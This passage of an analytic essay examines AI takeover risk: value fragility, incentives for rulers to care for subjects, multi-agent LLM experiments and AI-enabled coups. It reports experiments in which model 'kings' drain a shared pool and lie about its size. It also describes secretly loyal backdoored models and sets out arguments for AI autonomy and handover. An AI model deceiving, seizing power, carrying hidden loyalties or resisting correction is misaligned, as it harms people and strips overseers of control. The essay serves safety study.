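Grace objects that Yudkowsky's examples all leave out some part of human values entirely, while an AI that learns from a lot of data is more likely to get every part slightly wrong. Human faces are fragile in Yudkowsky's sense, since a face without a nose looks nothing like a typical face, but image generators almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, just as a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, one of Yudkowsky's examples. Grace suspects that writing values down by hand seemed closer to the plan in 2009, before deep learning became dominant.

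Grace also points out that people's values differ, and that even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their thinking happened to go. If an AI's values fell within the human range, its rule should be no worse, on average, than a future shaped by some other person's values.

This last point creates a problem for the strongest version of Yudkowsky's view. If very small differences in values ruin the future, then a world run by your neighbour would be nearly worthless by your standards. Anyone who finds that absurd has to accept that some errors in an AI's values would be too small to ruin the future.

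An AI whose judgement is always nearly right would choose a world nearly as good as the best one. Suppose it scores every possible world out of 100, and its score is never more than 3 points away from the right one. Then the world it scores highest is at most 6 points worse than the best one available. But this guarantee requires the 3-point limit to hold for every possible world. Developers can test an AI's judgement only on situations they can think of, and a powerful ruler could choose among worlds unlike any of them.

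The comparison with faces has the same weakness. Image generators produce typical faces, but a ruler that maximises a goal is more like someone searching for the image that scores highest on a face detector. Such a search can find images that no person would take for a face. Grace's argument is therefore more reassuring about an AI that keeps the world fairly familiar than about one that pushes its goal as far as it can.

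Grace also describes values that are safe only because of incentives. For example, particularly evil people mostly avoid doing anything too objectionable because it isn't in their interests. A ruler has fewer such incentives than anyone else, but human rulers do have some.

### Why rulers look after their subjects

Plenty of selfish rulers have built roads and kept the peace. The economist Mancur Olson explained this by comparing a roving bandit, who takes everything and moves on, with a stationary bandit, who settles down and takes a regular share. The stationary bandit gains from anything that makes his victims more productive. Suppose a ruler takes 40% of what people produce, and a road that costs 1 unit would let them produce 5 more. The ruler builds the road because he gets back 2 units for the 1 he spends.

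The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues focus on support rather than labour. In their theory, a ruler needs the support of a group called the "winning coalition" to stay in power. A dictator with $100 million to spend who depends on 100 generals can give each of them $1 million. A leader with the same budget who depends on 10 million voters could give each only $10, and will usually win more support by spending the money on something everyone can use, such as clean water.

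An AI ruler might have neither reason to look after people. If machines did nearly all the work, the same road might raise output by only 0.5 units, and the ruler would get back 0.2 of the 1 unit it spent. If machines also did the policing, the winning coalition might include no people. The AI would still provide public goods, but for machines to use, such as power lines and chip factories.

Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to states that people still govern. A state that is funded by taxes on AI profits and no longer needs its citizens' labour has little incentive to give them a say.

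This argument removes a reason for treating people well without giving a reason to treat them badly. Parents look after a newborn who can't work or vote for them, because they care about the baby. An AI with good goals could look after humanity for the same reason.

The incentives would also disappear gradually. While an AI still needed human workers, it would have Olson's reason to keep them fed and healthy, though not to keep them free. As robots replaced those workers, people's welfare would come to depend entirely on the AI's goals, which no one could correct by then.

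### Experiments with bosses and kings

Researchers have started to test how language models behave when they share a resource or hold power over others. Much of this work builds on GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the set-up. Agents play fishermen who decide each month how much to catch from a shared stock and then talk with one another. The game lasts 12 months unless the stock collapses first.

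Few of the original models kept the stock going. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) attributes most failures to an inability to reason about the long-term consequences of taking too much.

GovSim's agents all have equal power, but Borah's simulation, SovSim, gives one agent more power than the others. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. After each round, the money left in the pool doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 is left. In the equal version, each agent can take up to $30 a round. A "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In the harshest version, the king can also lie to the others about the size of the pool.

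The table gives the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, for six of the 11 models. Each entry is based on only five runs.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
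| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the kings did badly for themselves too, so these results are weaker evidence that power makes models selfish than they seem. Each agent earns a third of what it takes, plus a quarter of what everyone leaves in the pool. If the three peasants take $15 each in the first round, a king who takes the remaining $75 earns 25 points and then nothing, because the pool has collapsed. A king who also takes $15 earns 20 points a round, or 240 over the whole game.

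In a separate test, the six models chose between taking as much as possible at once and a sustainable strategy that yielded more over several rounds. Each chose the sustainable strategy at least 92% of the time. So the collapses are evidence that these models often fail to follow a strategy they seem able to recognize as better, which is different from pursuing a narrow goal effectively.

The more patient kings resemble the ruler in a takeover story more closely. Borah shows runs in which GPT-4o and o3 kept the pool going to the end. In both, the king took very little in the early rounds and a large share in the last, when it had no future income to protect. Olson would have predicted this from a selfish ruler, but an observer who saw only the first 11 rounds might have mistaken the king's restraint for kindness.

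Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, looked at what happens when agents can replace their leader. Eight agents shared a resource for up to six rounds. The researchers gave potential leaders personalities that ranged from altruistic to competitive. The leader proposed a policy and reported on the harvest, but each agent decided for itself how much to take. These are the results for GPT-4o when the instructions told agents to be truthful:

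| Type of leadership | Average rounds survived, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Permanent leader who favours the group | 5.8 |
| Elected leaders | 4.5 |
| No leader | 1.9 |
| Permanent competitive leader | 1.1 |

Results were best under a good leader whom nobody could replace and worst under a bad one. Elections lost some of the benefit of a good permanent leader but protected against a bad one, because the agents rarely voted for competitive candidates. This is useful evidence about institutions but weak evidence about what an AI would want as a ruler, because the researchers chose the leaders' personalities.

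Good rules also help less when resources are scarce. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents wrote and voted on their own rules for a shared fishery. When fish were plentiful, doing so raised the rate at which the whole community survived by 22.5 percentage points. When the fishery couldn't feed all five, the advantage disappeared.

None of this work comes close to testing a ruler nobody can remove. SovSim's peasants can't depose their king, but the researcher can stop the program, and the model playing the king gains nothing real by ruling. A model may also behave well because it has detected the test, or because it is playing the part of a decent king.

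The games also leave out the main worry about narrow ends, which is that an AI ruler might want something people have no use for and need none of the things people need. In the games, the king and the peasants earn money from the same pool, so a sensible king has a selfish reason to preserve it.

### Whether an AI's world could be good anyway

A world run for an AI's own purposes might still have value if the AI systems in it had lives that mattered. Barnett (2025), in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, thinks this is likely. He expects advanced AI systems to have preferences at least as diverse and complex as people's. He also thinks they may well be conscious, because consciousness seems to be widespread among animals, and acting intelligently in the real world takes sophisticated perception and planning. In an earlier essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he suggests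 that people expect unaligned AI to create little of value partly because they picture a paperclip maximizer.

Barnett thinks a mind's freedom shouldn't depend on what the mind is made of. He asks readers to imagine genetically engineered people who exist only to serve their parents. If one of these people developed a harmless wish to collect paperclips, the parents could replace or brainwash that person. Most people would find this horrifying, and Barnett thinks people who discuss aligning AI often propose something similar.

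This is a good argument for taking the interests of AI systems seriously, but it doesn't show that they would use the world well. Barnett's essay quotes Paul Christiano, who distinguishes an AI whose welfare matters from one that wants good things. A mind could have a rich inner life and want nothing except more trucks. Christiano compares unaligned AI to a company like PepsiCo as well as to a child. People may hope that their artificial children will fill the galaxy with a strange kind of art, but an automated PepsiCo, which the logistics AI would closely resemble, might fill it with whatever its version of profit is.

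Christiano thinks some unaligned systems could be "good successors", for example a civilisation that evolved much as ours did. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth nothing, the successor's world has to be worth at least 90% as much as an aligned AI's. He guessed, with great uncertainty, that unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms might recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing to align it.

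He would still much rather build an aligned AI, because people would then be free to change their minds later instead of living with the choice of an AI that had seized power.

Barnett's case for AI power doesn't cover a seizure either. He distinguishes violent disempowerment, which he opposes, from a peaceful kind in which people's share of wealth and influence shrinks while they go on living well. He compares the peaceful kind to what happened to the landowning aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. The aristocracy lost its dominance as a class, but many of its members grew richer by investing in industry, and most of the new wealth didn't come at their expense.

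*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) argues that legal freedoms would make a peaceful outcome more likely, because AI systems could then pursue their goals openly and would have less reason to deceive people. In the payoff calculation, these freedoms would raise the value of the AI's best lawful option, which matters most for an AI with modest aims.

Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote the work on lock-in, questioned the comparison with the aristocracy in a comment on Barnett's essay. Industrial workers and entrepreneurs gained on the aristocrats by earning money. AI systems might not be able to do the same, because developers could make so many copies that competition would push their wages down to the cost of running them. If so, people would keep most of the wealth unless somebody changed the rules or an AI took it by force. Barnett's peaceful route is therefore possible but may not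 happen by itself.

### Kind rule without consent

If an AI seized power and then ruled well, the Narrow use premise would be false, but people might still have a complaint. They could be healthy, rich and free in their private lives but unable to vote the AI out or change its decisions.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues strongly for letting AI systems make most important decisions. He thinks they could become wiser and more virtuous than people, and could avoid the kinds of moral errors that nearly every past society has made. He worries especially that a human government might ignore digital minds, which could come to vastly outnumber humans. He estimates that wise AI rule would benefit billions of beings for every person who lost political influence.

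He also argues that having a say may matter only because it leads to better decisions. Societies already let elected representatives decide most things and don't let children vote. Few people think that those who know nothing about cancer should help choose which treatments to develop. As a compromise, he suggests that humans could keep control of the solar system while AI systems decide what to do with the rest of the universe.

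His comparisons all involve some check on the people in charge. Voters can remove a representative, children grow up, and a patient can refuse a treatment. The subjects of a permanent AI ruler would have no such check. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, think this is wrong in itself. On their view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the kindness depends on the master's will. Bales's idea of domination allows for the same complaint.

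People who think political participation matters only for its results can reject this and still have a practical reason to want a way to remove the ruler, because nobody can be sure in advance that an AI is as wise as it seems. The experiment with elected leaders is a small illustration, since having a permanent leader was the best arrangement or the worst depending on who the leader was.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts much of this. Before any handover, he wants strong evidence that the AI isn't scheming, that its preferences are stable, and that it has made good decisions when less was at stake, such as in running a company. His argument therefore doesn't support an AI taking power before people can check these things.

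He is right to ask for evidence about an AI's motives as well as a good record at running a company, because an AI with bad goals would also run the company well while it waited for a chance to pursue them.

An AI that had seized power for good reasons could still answer the republican complaint by letting people vote on whether it should stay, and leaving if it lost. Its rule would then depend on their consent. But the takeover would have ended, because people would once again be deciding how to run the world.

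## How AI takeover compares with people using AI to seize power

People could also use AI to take control of a country, and perhaps of the world. They would need AI that obeys them, so this danger would remain even if researchers solved the alignment problem. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) compare the two dangers in *AI-enabled coups*. Both begin when people develop superhuman AI. In an AI takeover, misaligned AI seizes power for itself, while in an AI-enabled coup it seizes power for the small group that controls it. The report is about coups in single countries, but it suggests that the best way to take over the world might be to stage a coup in the country with the leading AI and expand from there.

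Power is already very unequal, though no small group comes close to controlling the world. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and the three richest men are worth around $1 trillion. But more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, even the richest country has at most a quarter of the world's income, and no company has as much as 1%.

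### Who ends up with power, and whether anyone sought it

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought who worked on both of those pieces, sorts the possibilities along two axes in *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*. One axis is whether people or AI systems end up with the power. The other is whether someone deliberately sought it or it built up without a plan. The logistics company could be involved in all four combinations:

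| | People end up with the power | AI systems end up with the power |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sought it | The owners order their AI to cut off a region's food until its government gives in | The AI cuts off the food on its own initiative, to protect its profit |
| Nobody planned it | Every customer buys the cheapest service, and a few owners end up with most of the economy | Every company and ministry hands its decisions to AI, until no person can change course |

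Only the case in which the AI acts on its own initiative could grow into an AI takeover.

Hadshar treats both axes as spectrums. A president who followed an AI's advice on everything would fall somewhere between human and AI power, and Hadshar expects most real scenarios to mix planning with accident. How fast power concentrates is separate from whether anyone planned it. A group of politicians could spend ten years deliberately turning a democracy into a dictatorship. Competing companies could release extremely persuasive AI before anyone had a defence, and most people could lose the ability to act in their own interests within months, without anyone intending it. To judge how deliberate a scenario is, Hadshar asks whether it helps to imagine someone consciously trying to concentrate power.

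People could also lose power without it becoming concentrated. If millions of AI systems with different goals ran the world between them, people would have no say, but no single system would be in charge. Hadshar calls this a power shift and doesn't know how likely it is compared with concentration.

### Losing power without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest account of how people could lose power to AI systems without anyone planning it. They argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed people to take part. People have some explicit control through their votes and purchases. They also have implicit control, because a state that needs taxpayers and soldiers can't neglect them completely. Both kinds of control weaken if AI does the work better and more cheaply.

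Once some organisations leave important decisions to AI, competition would push reluctant ones to do the same. Suppose two groups of companies each have half of a market. One keeps people in charge of every important decision and grows by 2% a year, while the other leaves those decisions to AI and grows by 10%. After 20 years, the companies run by people have 18% of the market, and after 40 years they have less than 5%. These growth rates are invented, but the shift doesn't require any manager or AI system to want power over anyone.

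People would probably notice, and they might try to use the state to protect their place in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies that profit from replacing people would spend some of their growing wealth on influencing politics and public opinion. If this worked, they could replace more people and grow richer still. Hadshar describes a similar process, in which losing one check on power makes the others easier to remove. These checks include laws and elections, the spread of money, weapons and the ability to earn a living among many different people, and people's ability to find out what is true.

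A state that stops depending on its people's work doesn't always turn against them. A commenter on Hadshar's notes gives the example of Norway, which became rich from oil and stayed a democracy. This is some evidence that an already rich democracy can share wealth that few of its citizens produce. But Norway is only one country, and it still needed most of its people's work, including that of nurses, builders and soldiers. Its people therefore kept much of the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove.

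### How AI could help a small group seize power

A ruler who wants to break the law needs other people to carry out the orders, and they can refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could weaken this check by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse.

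Suppose a president wants to cancel an election, and the plan needs 20 officials to cooperate. If each has an independent 90% chance of going along, the chance that all 20 will cooperate is 12%. If AI systems that obey the president do 15 of the 20 jobs, the plan needs just five people, and the chance rises to 59%. In reality officials watch each other, so one public refusal might encourage more, or an early success might win over the doubters. Either way, using AI would leave fewer people who could refuse first.

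Governments may have good reasons to introduce AI surveillance and drone police. Cotra suggests that countries might need them to prevent assassinations if intelligent drones could hunt down anyone in the world. The police drones would also be very useful to a president who wanted to arrest the opposition. Cotra considers this dependence on AI extremely precarious even if none of the systems is misaligned.

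A group without authority over the army could use secret loyalties instead. Someone who helps train a model might make it serve a particular person while it appears to serve its users. An army could buy such a model, find that it follows the law in every test, and learn only on the day of a coup that it takes orders from an executive at the company that made it. The army would consider the model misaligned, even though it does what the executive intended. If the model helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

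People could also seize power through exclusive access to the best AI systems. A few people at an AI company or in a government could then plan, hack and design weapons in ways nobody else could match. Leading companies already keep stronger models than the ones they sell. That gap alone gives their executives nothing like the power to seize a country, but outsiders might not know when it had become dangerous.

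A coup could also make an AI takeover easier. Steckler doubts that an AI could defeat the US military, mainly because people operate and guard the military's equipment. A president who replaced those people with obedient machines would remove that obstacle and would then rely entirely on the machines staying obedient.

### How likely a small group is to succeed

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (Torges 2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up in control of humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment in time, so that whoever controls an AI can rely on it to do what they intend. A group counts as in control if it can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove it. This includes a group that sets the goals of the AI systems that will run the world and then steps back.

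Torges focuses on the leaders of the most advanced autocracy, the most advanced democracy and the leading AI companies. He finds two routes more likely than the rest. In one, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, perhaps by stealing model weights, sabotaging rivals or investing on a huge scale. He gives this a 2–10% probability. Autocracies are currently behind in most respects, and the countries ahead of them can respond with export controls and better security. But if superintelligence takes a long time to arrive, industrial capacity may matter more, and he expects autocracies to have an advantage there.

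In the other leading route, a democratic head of government joins forces with a leading AI company. The government commands an army but lacks the best AI, which the company has. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8%. A company acting alone would have to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. Torges also includes a route in which the leaders of the most powerful states agree to share control.

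The 23% total is less precise than it looks. Torges added the midpoints of wide ranges, which he based on gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Nearly every route also depends on his 70% chance that a country gains a decisive strategic advantage over the others. Lowering that chance to 35% would nearly halve his total.

The figure also isn't directly comparable with estimates of AI takeover, because it leaves out worlds in which alignment fails. If superintelligence arrives and there is a 70% chance that alignment is solved in time, Torges's routes contribute about 16 percentage points of risk. If better research raised that chance to 90%, they would contribute about 21. Alignment research would therefore make AI takeover less likely but give more groups an AI that would obey them. It could still be well worth doing, because almost any benefit of superintelligence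 depends on AI being aligned.

### Which premises change when the ruler is a person

The Goals premise changes most. AI takeover requires an AI with misaligned, broadly scoped goals. When a person uses AI to seize power, the AI has to be obedient, and the ambition comes from the person. There is then no need to show that training would produce that ambition, or that power helps with most goals. Many people in history have wanted to rule as much of the world as they could.

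The Agency premise becomes easier to meet for a similar reason. A general could direct separate AI services to plan logistics, find vulnerable computers and fly drones, and none of them would need to pursue an outcome for years. Drexler's proposal to replace agents with bounded services would therefore protect much less against people using AI to seize power than against AI takeover.

Payoff still matters, because most people who could attempt a coup don't. By the earlier formula, an attempt is worth making only if its chance of success exceeds *b* + *c*, the value of the best lawful option plus the aversion to what the attempt requires. Suppose the president with the 20 officials values a comfortable retirement at 0.4, on a scale where success is 1 and prison is 0, and has an aversion to breaking the law worth 0.1. The attempt is then worth making only if its chance of success is above 50%,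 so the president would retire if the chance were 12% but try to stay if it were 59%, with no change in character or ambition.

Whether Seizure is easier for a person than for an AI depends on the person's position. A head of government already commands soldiers and police, can order factories to produce weapons, and can present each step as lawful. The head of an AI company has excellent software but no army, which is nearly the same starting position as a rogue AI's. This is one reason Torges gives company leaders a lower total.

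A human ruler would eventually die, so keeping the world on one course for centuries would require AI systems that kept enforcing the ruler's wishes. Permanent control would then depend on the same technology as in an AI takeover. The ruler would also risk the AI's idea of those wishes drifting, with nobody left to correct it.

For Narrow use, the two cases differ in what a bad ruler would be like. A human dictator would probably want recognisable things, such as luxury, admiration and safety for friends and family. But with machines doing the work and the policing, the dictator would no longer have the usual selfish reasons to provide for everyone else.

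Commenters on Hadshar's notes disagree about whether the kindness of AI's owners would be enough to protect everyone else. One argues that AI would create so much wealth that a single mildly altruistic owner could save everyone else by giving up perhaps a millionth of it. Another replies that most people would be under the power of someone less generous, and thinks that power over a separate group usually makes people callous. A third points to the European colonists who found moral justifications for slavery when they needed cheap labour. The generous owner would also need enough power to protect people from the other owners. If a single ruler controlled everything, the first commenter's argument would depend on that ruler's character.

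### Davidson's case that a human ruler might be worse

Forethought researcher Tom Davidson doubts the common assumption that a human takeover would be better than an AI takeover. His rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), first compares an average AI with an average person. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and ordinary life still does when they can get away with it. Developers, by contrast, try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour and can watch them far more closely than society watches anyone. Davidson thinks the models of the time were already nicer, more patient and more honest than people.

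Davidson compares the kind of AI that would attempt a takeover with the kind of person who would, since neither would be average. We know roughly how much human values vary, but the values of future AI systems could turn out to be very good or very strange. If only the worst AI systems seize power, this wider range is a reason to expect an AI takeover to be worse than a human one.

An invented example illustrates the effect. Of 100 possible AI systems, 80 would rule well and create a world worth 80 points out of 100, and 20 would rule badly and create a world worth 5. Of 100 political leaders, 90 ordinary ones would create a world worth 60, and ten ruthless ones would create a world worth 20. The average is 65 for the AI systems and 56 for the leaders. Now suppose that only one good AI, ten bad AIs, one ordinary leader and five ruthless leaders would seize power if they could.

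| Group | Better rulers | Worse rulers | Average value of their rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 AI systems | 80, worth 80 each | 20, worth 5 each | 65 |
| All 100 leaders | 90, worth 60 each | 10, worth 20 each | 56 |
| AI systems that seize power, mostly bad ones | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| Leaders who seize power | 1 | 5 | 27 |
| AI systems that seize power, whatever their values | 8 | 2 | 65 |

The AI systems are better than the human leaders on average, but the AIs that seize power are worse than the leaders who do. In the last row, one AI in ten seizes power whatever its values, and the average for those AIs goes back to 65, far above the human average.

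Davidson thinks the truth is closer to that last row than his first argument implies. Even an AI with admirable goals could have a reason to take over, because power would help it achieve them. Respect for law and other people's freedom, together with corrigibility (letting people correct it or switch it off), is more likely than admirable goals to stop it. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to instil these restraints, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give the AI good values.

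With the numbers above, AI takeover is better than people using AI to seize power as long as bad AI systems are less than about ten times as likely as good ones to seize power. In the first version of the example they are 40 times as likely, so AI takeover is worse. The comparison therefore depends on how closely an AI's restraint is tied to its other values, which nobody has measured in a system capable of a takeover.

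Davidson also expects the people who seize power to be especially narcissistic, ruthless and lacking in empathy. Some might be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely in an AI. If one of the five ruthless leaders were a sadist who would create a world so full of suffering that it was worth −100, the human average would fall from 27 to about 7, below even the mostly bad AI systems. But Davidson notes that many people do bad things to get or keep power, and a ruler with no rivals and plenty of everything would have less reason to. He adds that an AI able to take over would probably avoid stupid and damaging mistakes, though a human ruler could avoid them too by taking an AI's advice.

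### What critics say

Critics reply that failures of restraint and failures of values probably go together. If alignment is easy, developers will usually instill both restraint and good values, and AI takeovers will be rare. Most takeovers would then happen where alignment is hard and both have failed. Suppose the two kinds of world are equally likely. In the easy one, the chance of AI takeover is 2% and the AI's rule would be worth 65. In the hard one, the chance is 30% and its rule would be worth 10. About 94% of takeovers then happen in the hard world, and the average value after a takeover is only about 13. This objection is strong because it holds even if Davidson is right about the easy world.

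Another reply is that a model sacrifices nothing by behaving well. A language model that shares money fairly in an experiment, for example, has no use for the money. People, too, say they are more generous than they turn out to be when they have something to lose. Davidson also wrote before the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents weren't cruel but gave little weight to the people they harmed. A ruler with that attitude could do great damage without malice.

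Davidson himself raises a related doubt. Developers increasingly train AI systems on tasks that a computer scores automatically, such as writing software, and less on being helpful, harmless and honest. This training might give the systems drives to finish on time, use resources well and avoid anything the task doesn't need. He expects such systems to waste large parts of the future but still create a good deal of value. If the 80 good AI systems in the example would create a world worth only 30, the AI average would be 25, slightly below the human figure of 27, even if values had no effect on which systems seized power.

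Davidson names logistics among the industries whose AI systems might get little training in kindness, because they don't deal directly with the public. A logistics AI might therefore make a worse ruler than an AI trained to be a nurse or a teacher, though it wouldn't necessarily be more likely to seize power. He suggests training such systems in simulated companies, where they would work with colleagues and customers, and people would sometimes grade their behavior along the way.

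He leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad, but with low confidence. The critics' point about hard worlds seems to me at least as strong as his argument. There is still a case for treating human takeover as a serious danger even if he is wrong. In the invented example, a world run by the leaders who seize power is worth less than half as much as one run by the average leader, and nobody could vote them out.

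### Where the remedies conflict and where they agree

Centralising AI development is the clearest case where reducing the risk of AI takeover could make it easier for people to seize power. If ten projects each have an independent 3% chance of building an AI that attempts a takeover, the chance that at least one does is 26%, compared with 3% for a single project. A single project could also slow down without worrying about competitors. But its leaders would have exclusive access to the most powerful technology in the world, and a government that ran the project would combine that technology with an army, the partnership that worries Torges.

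AI 2040's *Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, takes the opposite approach. They had predicted that the present race would end in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and their plan is meant to prevent both. Humanity would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Rival powers would be able to destroy each other's AI computing capacity. With dozens of companies at the frontier, it would be harder for one group to dominate, but alignment could fail in more places. The plan therefore relies heavily on the delay to give researchers time to make every company's systems safe. The delay helps against both dangers, as long as no government or company uses it to get ahead in secret.

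Obedience causes a second conflict. An AI that always obeys won't seize power for itself, but it will help whoever controls it seize power. An AI that refuses some orders could resist a power grab, as soldiers do when they refuse to fire on a crowd, but it will be harder to control if its judgement is wrong.

A limited kind of refusal avoids much of this conflict. If the owners told the logistics AI to cut off a region's food, it could decline, explain why and still let them switch it off or replace it. It wouldn't lock them out of the company's computers or send the trucks on its own initiative. The owners would have to find people to do the job, who might also refuse. This protection fails if the owners can retrain the AI to comply, so someone other than the owners needs a say in what it will refuse.

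Governments and companies already disagree about who should control how AI is used. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a warning shot for the risks of concentrated power. A company that can restrict what an army does with AI is a check on the government, but it also has power over national defence that voters didn't give it. It would be better to set the limits in public laws than to leave them to either side, provided that the government couldn't quietly change those laws.

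Other measures work against both dangers. Inspectors who look for hidden goals in a model could find a secret loyalty as well as an accidental fault. If several people from different institutions had to approve any major change to a model or any use of it in weapons, neither a rogue executive nor a rogue AI could easily act alone. Tamper-proof records would help investigators catch either. An army could also buy models from several developers, so that no single secretly loyal or misaligned model controlled all its equipment. None of this would stop a group that controlled all the inspectors and approvers, so inspectors and approvers need to be independent of the people they check.

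Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) warns both about AI systems that act against people and about people who use AI to seize power. He wants democracies to stay ahead of autocracies in AI, with firm limits on how democracies use it at home. Staying ahead would make Torges's autocratic route less likely, but if it meant that democracies built more powerful systems sooner, researchers would have less time to align them.

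After Axios reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI, Amodei denied in November 2026 that he wanted people to "surrender human free will" and said he had constantly argued that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. Lovely (2026) recounts this in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* and objects that the AI companies are racing to build machines that replace people, and that nobody voted for this. Limits on how a government or company uses superintelligence wouldn't answer that objection, because the public would still have had no say in whether to build it.
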